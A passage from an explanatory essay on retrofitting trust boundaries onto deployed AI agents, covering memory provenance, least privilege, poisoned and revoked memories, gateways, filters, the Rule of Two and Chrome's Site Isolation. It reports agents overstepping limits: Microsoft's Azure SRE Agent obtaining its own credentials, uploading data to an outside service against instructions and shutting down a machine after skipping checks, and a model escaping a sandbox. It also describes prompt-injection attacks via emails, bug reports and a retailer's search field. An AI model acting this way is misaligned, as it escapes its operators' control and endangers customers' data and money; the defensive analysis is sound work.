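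Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones. Falsely marking 10% of records as confirmed by the user let 8.8% of attacks through, so a firm that hurriedly labels its old notes could end up less safe than one that leaves them unlabeled. A record of few successful attacks doesn't guarantee safety either. In one set of tests, only 8% of attacks succeeded, but 99% of the attack memories presented outside text as the user's own history or established practice.

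If the firm has kept its old emails and logs, it can search them for the origin of each note. A match is enough to mark a note as untrusted. But a note without a match may still have come from an outside email that the assistant reworded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a match a "candidate" link, meaning that content may have passed from one text to the other. The paper reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and finds little reporting of records protected against tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from source to action.

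Good labels would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's notes come from outsiders and that each task reads 20 notes. If the notes are independent, the chance that a task reads at least one outsider's note is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the firm has no labels and distrusts every unlabelled note, the figure is 100%, so labels would clear about two-thirds of tasks. In practice, the notes are not independent, because the harness retrieves the ones that match the request. For a request to pay Acme, it retrieves notes about Acme, many of which came from Acme's emails, so payments would be affected more often than internal reports.

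The firm can also ask a clerk to confirm each note only when a payment depends on it. In 50 cases where Xu and colleagues left out the supporting record, a single confirmation was enough for the action to proceed. Confirming 5,000 notes in advance, at a minute each, would take 83 hours, and the clerk would probably stop reading them long before the end.

### Permissions that nobody has measured

Labels matter less if the assistant can't do much harm, so the firm might start by removing the permissions the assistant doesn't need, of which there are usually many. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

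In one example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. But the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve a different repository.

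The usual way to find out which permissions an account needs is to look at which ones it has used. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that analyses up to 90 days of an account's activity and writes a policy based on it. This works well for a program that does the same job every night, but less well for the accounts assistant, even for jobs that never vary, because a job that comes up once a year on an unpredictable date has only about a 25% chance of falling within the 90 days.

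An agent can also reach the same goal by different routes. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a medical assistant that may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order when helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same tasks. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

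The accounts assistant could find out what the firm owes Acme by querying the ledger or by opening Acme's monthly statement in a shared folder. If it happened to use only the ledger for 90 days, the generated policy would remove its access to the folder. The assistant would fail the first time it tried the folder, even though the policy matched the logs.

Logs can also make a policy too broad, because they record what the agent used, not what it needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. A policy based on those agents' logs would allow the unnecessary tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructing and training agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. A firm that did this before collecting logs would get a record closer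 to what its agents need. But if an injected instruction once made the assistant share a file, the logs would still make file sharing look necessary.

The records have gaps. AWS warns that its data on when an account last used a service includes refused requests and doesn't track PassRole, the permission to hand a role to another service. According to *VEPA* (2026), overly permissive rules are a central concern when software learns access rules from sparse logs.

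Logs are a better guide when the agent has few tools. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes agents whose records contained only 6 to 42 kinds of action. On one benchmark, a single state machine (a diagram of which step may follow which) fitted the behaviour of all four models tested. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) relies on similar regularities to block any action that doesn't fit known legitimate runs, which works only if somebody has checked that those runs were legitimate.

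A firm can also experiment instead of reading logs. *PRISM* (2026) reruns tasks in a resettable sandbox to find out which privileges they can do without. Its evaluation covered 325 tasks and 160 tools. To do the same for the accounts assistant, the firm would need realistic copies of its ledger and mailbox, and a simulated bank.

Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for a short time. The agent starts with a small set and requests more from a budget, and each extra permission costs more as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to change something or send data outside. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the cost is multiplied by

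1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. The system always refuses the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that added it, because the agent may remember what it read. The researchers have not tested how well this works in practice. The method also assumes that the session's context and memory are discarded at the end, but the accounts assistant keeps its notes.

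### The bill in the email

Under that rule, the accounts assistant could not do its main job in one session. The job requires it to read untrusted emails from suppliers, read the sensitive ledger, and make payments. The clerks want it to pay bills described in emails, which is the flow the boundary is meant to stop.

A proper payment and a fraudulent one leave the same record of actions, so a programmer can't find this problem by looking for misbehaviour. In both cases, an email arrives, the assistant reads an account number from it, and the harness pays that account. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies rules that look back through an agent's tool calls, including rules about where a payee came from. Such a rule can establish that an account number came from an email, but it doesn't evaluate the meaning of free text. It therefore can't establish that the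 email is a genuine bill, and has to treat the real supplier and the fraudster alike.

Suppose the firm pays 200 invoices a month, and 20 of them go to accounts that are not yet in the ledger. When the programmer switches on the ledger check, it blocks those 20 payments. Nearly all of them are legitimate, so the check looks like a fault to the clerks. A clerk under pressure may copy the account number from the email into the ledger. The payment then passes the check, even though the outsider's text has again determined where the money goes.

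The firm therefore has to replace the feature as well as block it. The assistant could prepare a new supplier record, and a clerk could call the supplier on a number from an independent source before approving it. At ten minutes a call, 20 new accounts would take a little over three hours a month. That is a reasonable amount of work for an accounts department, but somebody has to agree to it before the check goes live.

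Other dependent routines are harder to see. A clerk may have learned that forwarding a supplier's message with the words "please sort this out" gets the invoice filed, the ledger corrected and a reply sent. Nobody designed that workflow, so no specification describes it, and the firm may discover it only when it stops working. The repair also has no single correct setting. *VEPA*, which updates an agent's rules as failures occur, has to balance each repair against preserving what the existing rules already get right.

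### Software on other companies' schedules

If the firm wants the ledger to enforce each clerk's limits, the clerk's identity has to pass from the client through the tool server to the ledger. Three different companies may have written these programs, and the boundary starts to work only when all three support it. Until then, the ledger also has to accept the old shared credential. Anyone who can still use that credential can bypass the new check, so the firm doesn't yet get its full protection.

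Software suppliers sometimes withhold information that the check needs. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, examined what happens in five memory systems when a new fact replaces an old one. One system, Zep, can mark the old fact as revoked in its database, but it omits the mark from everything it returns to applications. Customers therefore can't write a filter to exclude revoked facts.

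Shen and colleagues found that langmem overwrote outdated memories in only some of their scenarios, although its documentation describes a manager that updates or removes them. In mem0, one setting controls whether searches return expired facts. Changing it switched the agents from safe to unsafe behaviour in 39 of 81 matched comparisons. A vendor that changed the default for such a setting in an update could remove a customer's protection without changing the customer's code.

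The model can change as well. *AgentAssay* (2026) opens with a hypothetical company whose agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday. The provider updates the model without notice, and by Wednesday the rate is 71%. If the company had added a trust boundary on Tuesday, its engineers would probably have blamed it for the drop.

### Testing the changed agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of such controls should measure wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay and compatibility with existing identity systems, as well as attacks prevented. Wrongful refusals are hard to measure because an agent already fails some tasks for other reasons.

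Suppose the assistant completes 84% of its tasks now and would complete 77% with the new boundary. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 500, or 1,000 runs in total. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. Bigger drops are much cheaper to detect. The fall from 93% to 71% in the support example would take about 45 runs per version.

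A single pass through a large set of tasks can still give a misleading score. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. For the same agent, the highest and lowest scores in ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose its most likely next token. A drop of two or three points between one pass before the change and one pass after it may therefore be random variation.

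*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeated runs and discusses paired comparisons, in which both versions attempt the same tasks. Pairing can save a lot of work. If 10% of tasks were completed only by the old version and 3% only by the new one, running both versions on just over 200 tasks would be enough to detect the difference.

An average can also hide the group of users that the boundary hurts most. If new suppliers account for 5% of tasks and all of those tasks fail, the overall success rate falls only from 84% to about 80%. Detecting that drop would take roughly 1,300 runs per version. Testing new suppliers separately would reveal the problem in a handful of runs, but someone would first have to think of them as a separate group.

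The firm can't pay 500 real invoices twice, so it has to build test copies of its systems first. If a clerk needs three minutes to judge whether each run was correct, checking 1,000 runs takes 50 hours. When the provider changes the model, the firm may have to repeat some of this work.

### Recovery after a violation

Suppose the firm learns in April that a fraudster sent the message about Acme's new account that the assistant saved as a note on 2 March. The firm should first suspend the assistant's payments and revoke its access tokens, so that the note can't do more damage during the investigation. Then somebody has to find everything the note has influenced.

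With provenance records, the firm could list every later note, report and ledger entry derived from the email. Without them, it can search for "4417", which finds direct copies but misses a note that says "Acme's bank details are up to date". *MemAudit* (2026) addresses cases where harm has occurred and nobody knows which memory caused it. It estimates how the agent's behaviour would change without each memory, looks for entries that fit oddly with the rest, and ranks the suspicious entries for removal. Removing them substantially reduced attack success in two kinds of agent. But the method starts from a harmful action that somebody has noticed, so it may miss false notes that haven't yet caused one.

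Many memory systems mark a false fact as revoked instead of deleting it, so auditors can still see it. The mark has no protective effect unless something checks it. Shen and colleagues gave the memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the revoked policy let one operator transfer up to $1,000,000, and the replacement forbade it.

Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter switched off both returned the two policies and ranked the revoked one first. The revoked policy tended to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. The agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in its context showed which fact was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before the model saw them reduced it to zero.

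A provenance label would not have helped here, because both policies came from the organisation. A useful label has to show whether a fact is still valid as well as where it came from. For systems that don't show validity, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for conflicting facts and withholds the older one. When it had no dates, an early version guessed which fact was older. In one case it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict.

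Deletion works well when the firm knows what to delete. In tests reported in *MemPoison*, removing the known poisoned entry from the store and repeating the search restored correct behaviour in more than 90% of cases. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can survive in summaries, search indices and copies, and reappear after an apparent clean-up. Plans the agent has already made may also depend on the deleted record.

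*memorywire* (2026) reports a test that measures both sides of a clean-up. It puts 30 poisoned entries into a memory store, applies a recovery method and computes

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER is the share of poison removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, RR is resistance to the poison's return, and H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero. Wiping the store removes all the poison but scores zero because nothing useful remains. Doing nothing also scores zero.

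Recorded provenance and rollback to an earlier copy were the most effective methods. *memorywire* is a format that stores provenance, so its developers have an interest in this result. A scanner for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact contains nothing suspicious. When a hostile line was embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory, no automatic method could remove it and preserve the rest of the store, because deleting the entry also deleted a true fact. Those entries went to a person. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tries to avoid the choice between keeping and deleting a memory by gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing useful ones.

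If the firm restores the assistant's notes from 1 March, it removes the fraudulent note but also loses every legitimate one saved since, so a longer delay means losing more notes. Restoring the notes does not change the ledger, the shared folder or other agents' memories. Jing and colleagues list recovery of persistent state among the less systematically studied problems. Deleting notes also can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so the firm still has to call the bank and warn anyone who received the false details.

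### When an agent is easy to change

Some agents in production store almost no data and have few permissions, so a firm can add a trust boundary to them in a day. One example is an agent that tells suppliers whether their invoices have been paid. Its only tool takes an invoice number and returns "paid" or "not paid". The agent keeps nothing between questions, so it has no old notes to label, and its one permission is easy to review.

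If the firm decides that suppliers may ask only about their own invoices, the programmer can change the tool to take the supplier's identity from the login, much as Quarkslab did with the patient number. The new rule takes effect with the next question. The programmer can test the tool's code directly, without hundreds of runs, because the rule doesn't depend on what the model does.

This holds if the agent keeps no state between sessions, each of its tools does one narrow thing, and the firm controls both the tools and the programs that call them. Users' legitimate tasks must also work without the flow that the new boundary blocks. Many customer-service and lookup agents probably meet these conditions. A general coding agent usually doesn't, even with its memory switched off, because its users expect it to follow instructions in files and its shell can reach whatever the machine can.

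The firm also has to look for state stored outside the agent, because switching off the accounts assistant's notes would make it stateless only from that day on. If the assistant has been editing supplier records on the basis of emails, account numbers from those emails are still in the ledger, and the new payment check would accept them as the firm's own.

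## Boundaries added to products already in use

A firm can add a trust boundary to an agent that only looks up invoices in a day, but adding one to a larger product can take years. In one of the best-documented cases, Google's engineers spent five years separating websites from one another in the Chrome browser while people kept using it.

### Chrome's Site Isolation

A web page often includes frames from other sites, such as an advertisement or a video. From the late 2000s, Chrome displayed pages in renderer processes, which ran separately with few privileges and were controlled by a more privileged browser process. This helped protect the rest of the computer from hostile pages. But pages from different sites could share a renderer, and only checks inside the renderer kept them apart, so an attacker who took over the renderer through a bug could get around those checks.

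*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how the Chrome team moved the checks out of the attacker's reach. Chrome locks each renderer process to a single site, and the browser process keeps its own record of which site that is. The browser process consults this record when a renderer asks for cookies, saved passwords or stored data, so a renderer should gain nothing by claiming to belong to another site. Spectre, a family of attacks that can let a page read anything in its process's memory even if the browser has no bugs, made the project more urgent in 2018.

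Frames caused the most disruption, because Chrome's code relied on one process holding the whole page. The "find in page" command, for example, could search every frame in turn. Now the browser process has to collect matches from each renderer and combine them, without revealing to one site whether the word appears on another. *Site Isolation*, a set of slides by Oskov and Reis about the same project, lists 31 features that the team had to update, including printing, spellcheck and password management.

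Around 350 people contributed about 4,000 commits, which added or changed roughly 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. The team released the work in stages. It first separated browser extensions from web pages, which affected about 1% of page loads, and then let companies choose a few valuable sites to isolate. Those companies reported at least 24 problems early on. Google released the full desktop version in May 2018.

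The median user's browser then ran 6.2 renderer processes instead of 4.4. Each process was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing. Going back to a recent page slowed more, from 177 to 227 milliseconds in the faster cases.

In the next six months, Google received two reports of bugs that let one site bypass the rules separating it from others, compared with nine in the six months before. Site Isolation limited the harm from those two. The numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other kinds of bug. The new boundary also made some earlier patches unnecessary. Browser makers had responded to Spectre by making clocks less precise and changing how browsers compile JavaScript, which slowed some workloads by up to 15%. Chrome dropped the compiler changes and restored precise timing wherever Site Isolation was on.

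The team deliberately left some gaps so that existing websites would keep working. Chrome treats all of a company's addresses under one domain as a single site, because up to 13.4% of page loads use a feature that lets related addresses share data. Pages can still load images and scripts from other sites. Chrome withholds a response only if it confirms that the contents are a type of document or data that pages have no reason to embed. Relying on the type that each server declared would have blocked 20% of responses, including working scripts with the wrong label. Checking the contents first reduced this to below 1%.

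Some routes still lacked the new check. Oskov and Reis describe one in IndexedDB, a browser feature that lets websites store data on the user's computer. The browser process used the site identity that a renderer supplied without checking it, so any renderer could read or delete another site's data. Reis and colleagues describe a design that prevents this by tying a communication channel to one site, so the renderer has no way to request another site's data. Quarkslab did much the same when it removed the patient number from its medical tool's inputs.

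The full version used too much memory for phones, which have less of it and usually show one tab at a time, so fewer frames can share a process. In September 2019, Google released a version for Android that isolated only sites where users log in with a password. According to Oskov and Reis, that version did not yet protect against an attacker who had taken over a renderer.

Chrome's engineers had two advantages that a firm with an old agent usually lacks. They could identify almost any page's site from its address, so existing web content had usable labels, whereas the firm's old notes have none. Google also controlled the code on both sides of the new boundary, so it didn't have to wait for another company to support it.

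### Four incidents without an attacker

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) After a year in production, Microsoft published an account of how it had rebuilt the agent in response to four incidents, some of them in tests:

- The agent's temporary GitHub credential expired during an early test. The agent read its own source code, worked out the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials to disk so that it could use them again.
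- An alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the picture, although its prompt told it not to. This was a test image, but the agent could have sent a customer's data in the same way.
- During an investigation, the agent found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
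- The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others). The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

None of these incidents involved an attacker, so a defence against prompt injection would have had nothing to detect. Microsoft notes that an attacker could cause the same failures through any text the agent reads. It therefore designed the new version on the assumption that the agent will eventually do anything its environment permits.

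### Microsoft's four layers

In the original design, the harness and the code that the model wrote ran on the same machine, which also held the harness's credentials. A check in the harness could inspect the agent's commands, but the agent could read, change or stop the check. This access let the agent copy the login procedure.

Microsoft now gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and runs the model's code and tools there. The harness runs elsewhere and communicates with that machine through a narrow interface. The agent can still install software and start programs freely, but the network boundary rejects every connection Microsoft's rules do not allow, so an attempt to upload a screenshot to an unknown service would fail.

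Anthropic found that a similar split in its service for running agents also improved speed and reliability. Claude can start reasoning before its container has started, and the harness logs every step outside the container, so a container failure no longer ends the run.

Separating the machines doesn't protect credentials that the tools inside still need. Git, for example, needs a credential to change a repository on GitHub, and any other program on the same machine could steal that credential. Microsoft gives git a meaningless placeholder instead. When git sends its request, a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation.

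This design is well suited to a retrofit because existing tools request credentials in the usual way and don't need rewriting. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement with sandboxes from the cloud company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials to outgoing requests.

The proxy does not help when a secret arrives as ordinary data, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes these secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it removes only the ones it can detect.

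The next layer decides which actions need a person's approval. Microsoft wants an independent guard outside the agent to judge each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent could then automatically restart a disposable test machine that has stopped responding, but after only three of five checks, it would have to wait for approval to shut down an important machine.

This design depends on the guard checking the agent's claims for itself. If the agent reports that all five checks passed, the guard has to confirm this from the logs, because otherwise it will accept the report even when the agent is wrong.

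The last layer sets up the environment before the agent starts to reason, giving it only the tools, credentials and memories that the caller's role allows. A reader can watch the agent's work but not direct it. A user can chat with the agent but not change shared settings or memories. An operator can change those, and an administrator can also approve actions that need high privileges. An action is permitted only if it lies within both the caller's rights and the agent's, so the environment can narrow the caller's authority but the agent can never widen it.

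### How much of the rebuild is finished

Microsoft has finished the parts that address the first two incidents. The other two depend on work that is still under way.

| Incident | Intended repair | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent obtained its own credential | A separate virtual machine and single-use placeholders | In use |
| It uploaded an image to an outside service | Network access denied by default | In use |
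| It memorised a customer's secret | A filter on tool results | Internal pilot |
| It shut down a machine after incomplete checks | Approval based on operation, target and evidence | Under development |

The rebuilt product also includes the role-based environments. They address the separate risk that a user with few rights could use the agent's permissions or plant a memory that later affects an administrator.

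Until the guard is ready, the agent can read without approval, needs a person's approval for any change, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but blunt, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as changing an important one. This arrangement also relies on people reading the requests. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and a missing fourth check is much harder to notice.

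Microsoft acknowledges it still finds gaps. In one it recently closed, the agent could perform a blocked action through another execution channel that skipped the check. In another, an MCP server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server, and the protocol could not detect the change. Researchers had already found both failures in other agents, which suggests that a company can understand the problem well and still miss a way around its boundaries.

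The account is Microsoft's own description of a product it sells, and it gives no attack success rates or figures for completed tasks, approvals or the cost of the rebuild. It is good evidence that these boundaries can be added to a working product, but it doesn't show how much safer they made it. Chrome's engineers reported much more, including memory use, delays and the number of bugs before and after.

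### Limits on network access

Many firms can't rebuild the whole agent, so they will start with a smaller repair. An obvious one is to deny network access by default. This would have stopped the screenshot from reaching the text-recognition service, and many companies already own the equipment to do it.

Attackers can steal data through the destinations that the agent needs. Microsoft's agent must be able to reach GitHub, but an attacker can have it post stolen data to a public page there and then collect the data. EchoLeak similarly used an approved Microsoft Teams service. Microsoft therefore ties each credential to a particular repository and operation as well as to a website.

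A short list of permitted destinations can also make an agent useless for research. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar notes that each new integration requires a change to the list, and that failures can be hard to debug. He suggests recording which services normally receive each secret, then blocking any attempt to send it elsewhere. To avoid writing the list by hand, a firm could assume that the first recorded use of each secret was legitimate, but if an attacker has already taken over the agent, the firm may approve the attacker's address.

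McKerchar reports that most harnesses now include a sandbox that runs on the agent's own machine, but often leave it off by default. Even with the sandbox on, an agent that holds a secret and has internet access can send the secret out through an allowed connection.

### Gateways in front of tools

A tool gateway is a program that receives every tool call and decides whether to pass it on. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises advice from security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, for companies whose agents are already running. Their most important recommendation is that the gateway refuse every call that no rule permits. Companies can write the rules in existing policy software such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent.

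The same advice covers what the agent reads. A firm should limit a database query to the records the user is allowed to see and filter the results before they reach the model's context.

Firms often run a gateway in logging mode first to see which calls it would block, an approach McKerchar recommends as a practical way to start. The AWS and SANS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the rules that detect unusual behaviour. The riskiest agents keep running during that month, and a gateway that only logs does not stop their harmful calls.

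Gateways also differ in how much they leave to the agent. In a loose one, the agent writes the whole web request, and a proxy adds the credential. McKerchar warns that a compromised agent could then address the request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the credential there. In a stricter one, the agent can only choose a tool and fill in a few fixed inputs. A separate program writes the request, adds the credential and returns the parsed answer. McKerchar found no single project that offers all of this, and suggests that firms start with their three to five most sensitive integrations.

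Even under the strict version, an attacker can misuse the tool itself. If the accounts assistant can call the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount, an attacker can steal money without the bank credential. The gateway therefore still needs the ledger check and, for any rule about amounts, a record of where each amount came from.

The firm must also control changes to the gateway, because an injected instruction to install a new tool could otherwise create a route that no rule covers. McKerchar recommends that agents propose new tools as code changes, which a person reviews before they take effect. A programmer who sees one such request a week can probably review it, but a clerk can't reasonably do so.

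### A filter in front of the model

Filters that scan a model's inputs and outputs are easy to add because the rest of the agent stays the same, but they are also easy to bypass. For example, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that researchers at Rein Security examined a large retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March 2026. A filter kept conversations in the chat window to shopping, but the search field in the same app had weaker filtering, and the researchers used it to send the assistant instructions.

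The assistant could also fetch outside websites to compare products, so the researchers could feed it text through a page they controlled. They say they obtained details of the assistant's prompt and tools, and then ran their own code on the machine behind it. They used only the app's public interface.

Rein Security told the retailer the next day. When it published its report about four months later, on 16 July, it said the retailer still had not fixed the flaws. The firm withheld the retailer's name, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. It had also set out to show that such filters are insufficient. Still, the reported failure is familiar, because the filter covered only one of several routes to the model.

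Extending the filter to the search field would have closed that route. It would not have shown the retailer what the assistant did after accepting a request, because this kind of filter checks the text entering and leaving the model but not the web pages and tools the assistant uses in between. The assistant would also still have been able to run code on the machine, which anyone who found another way in could have exploited.

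### Removing one of three capabilities

A firm can also remove one of the capabilities that make an attack harmful, rather than check each action. Simon Willison, who proposed the Dual LLM pattern, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three abilities can follow an outsider's instructions to find a secret and send it out.

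Meta's broader Rule of Two limits an agent to at most two of three capabilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. It covers fraudulent payments as well as stolen files. The accounts assistant has all three capabilities, and removing any of them would change its job.

| Capability removed | What the assistant can no longer do | What an attacker might still do |
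| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing untrusted input | Read suppliers' emails | Benefit from false notes saved earlier |
| Access to sensitive systems | Consult the ledger or use the firm's bank account | Have it send misleading emails in the firm's name |
| Changing things outside itself | Pay invoices or send email | Get a false account number into a payment that a clerk then makes |

The last option is probably the most practical for the firm. The assistant would read emails, look up the ledger and prepare payments for a clerk to make. But a clerk who trusts the assistant may copy the wrong account number into the bank's website. The firm would be replacing an automatic check with a human one, which works only if the clerk compares the number with an independent source.

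A firm might try to keep all three capabilities by dividing them between two agents, one that reads the emails and one that makes payments. This helps if the first agent can pass on only an invoice number and an amount. If it can pass on free text, an instruction in an email can reach the second agent, and the two agents together still have all three capabilities.

The Rule of Two also guards against attackers more than mistakes. Azure SRE Agent needed no untrusted input to shut down the wrong machine. It had access to a sensitive system, the power to change it and a misleading memory, so an agent that followed the rule could have made the same mistake.

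McKerchar accepts that the rule conflicts with what people want from agents, and says pilot projects fail when the agent is too restricted to be useful. He also says the threat is still mostly theoretical, since the best-known examples come from researchers. But he cites an April 2026 Google study of public web pages that found real injections and a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. The study counted attempts, so the rise doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

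### Adoption of separation designs

CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern would let an agent keep all three capabilities by separating the model that plans from the text that outsiders write. McKerchar reported in 2026 that no mainstream harness had adopted either design, citing Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI as examples.

The closest thing to adoption since then is in Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building agents. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), Microsoft announced that the library now includes FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues tested, with its labels, policy checks and second model for untrusted text.

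In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. If the main model has read the report and follows the instructions, it can open the file, but the software marks the contents as private. The software then blocks the comment, or asks a person whether to post it, because the comment tool accepts only public information.

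FIDES is still experimental, and programmers have to switch it on. They can add it to an existing agent without changing how the tools work, but they have to label each source of data. Microsoft says FIDES treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the accounts assistant's programmer forgot to label the mail tool, Acme's email would count as trusted and the payment check would accept it. Xu and colleagues' check for memories has the opposite default, which causes more disruption but fails safely. Microsoft has asked developers whether FIDES should have a stricter default.

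Google says that a model called the User Alignment Critic checks the actions proposed by the agent in Chrome. Its design was inspired partly by the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives a description of each action but not the web page that prompted it. It resembles the judge that Xiang and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness, because the main model still reads the web page and chooses the actions.

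The agent also undoes some of the separation between websites that Site Isolation had provided. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each website as a trust zone that the browser should keep apart from the others. When an agent reads a bank's page and then a public forum, text from both ends up in one context, even though Chrome loaded the pages in separate processes.

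Google's answer is Agent Origin Sets, a feature that limits the agent to sites relevant to its task. Google Cloud describes it as an extension of Site Isolation. It is an attempt to enforce T, what the task needs, at the level of whole websites. According to ARMO, a security vendor, the feature is live only in a reduced form and Google is still deciding on its final form.

Google's separate Gemini agent combines many of the partial repairs. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes virtual machines for running code, classifiers that scan incoming text, fixed rules for outgoing links, and a mixture of rules and models that check commands. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with large effects and hands the browser to the user when it reaches a login page. The paper describes no labels that follow data from an email to a later action. The planning model also reads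 outside text after the classifiers scan it, whereas CaMeL would keep that text from the planning model.

By October 2026, one widely available library offered separation as an option, and Chrome had adopted a related but weaker check. None of the harnesses McKerchar named appears to use CaMeL's design by default, probably partly because of CaMeL's low task completion rates in tests.

### Whether better models will make rebuilding unnecessary

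A firm might reasonably wait to add a boundary. Chrome's rebuild took five years, and prompt injection success rates have fallen substantially from one model to the next. By the time the firm finishes the boundary, the model may seldom make the mistakes the boundary was meant to stop.

Experience with harnesses offers some support for waiting. Anthropic writes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and that these can become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the end of its context, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the context. Work on a fix like this is wasted once a model no longer needs it. But Anthropic made this point in describing how it separated the harness from the code that Claude runs, so it evidently doesn't regard that boundary as a temporary workaround.

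Microsoft answers that better models will make fewer mistakes but won't reduce the damage when one happens. It compares agents to human operators, who get limited accounts and audit trails however good their judgement is. In its view, a better model lets more actions go ahead without review, but the controls still determine which ones.

The difference matters because firms give better models more to do. If an agent takes n actions, each with probability p of being a harmful mistake that costs L on average, the expected loss is

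n × p × L

Suppose the accounts assistant makes 200 payments a month and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and each mistake costs the firm £1,000. The expected loss is £200 a month. A new model gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong, so the firm lets it make 2,000 payments a month, and a mistake now costs £10,000 on average. The expected loss rises to £2,000 a month, although the model is ten times as reliable. A limit on the size of payments would reduce the loss with either model.

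More capable models can also be better at getting around a check within their reach. Azure SRE Agent had to understand the harness's source code to rebuild the login procedure, which a weaker model might have failed to do. OpenAI's long-running model escaped a sandbox that had stopped earlier models.

Some boundaries provide information that no model can work out, such as who supplied an old note or whether the person typing is really the director. Waiting for better models makes more sense when the boundary only compensates for poor judgement, as with a second model that looks for suspicious instructions. It also makes sense when the agent's mistakes are easy to undo.
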